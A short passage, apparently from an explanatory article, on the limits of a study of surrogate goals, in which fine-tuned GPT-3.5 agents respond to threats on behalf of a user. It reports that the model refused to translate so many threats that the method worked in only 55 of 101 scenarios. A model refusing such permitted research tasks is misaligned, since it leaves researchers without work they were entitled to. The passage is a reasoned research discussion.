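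The numbers come from models that were several generations old by 2026, and Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Before the main test, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. So the researchers had to write instructions that produced more varied and sensible behaviour.

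The test also had no real threatener, so although it shows that a model can treat two threats alike, it doesn't show that someone like Alice would trust it to do so or choose the harmless threat. Real threats may not have an obvious harmless equivalent. For example, if Bob could answer hostile advertisements with his own, it isn't clear what his agent should do when Alice threatens to burn her money.
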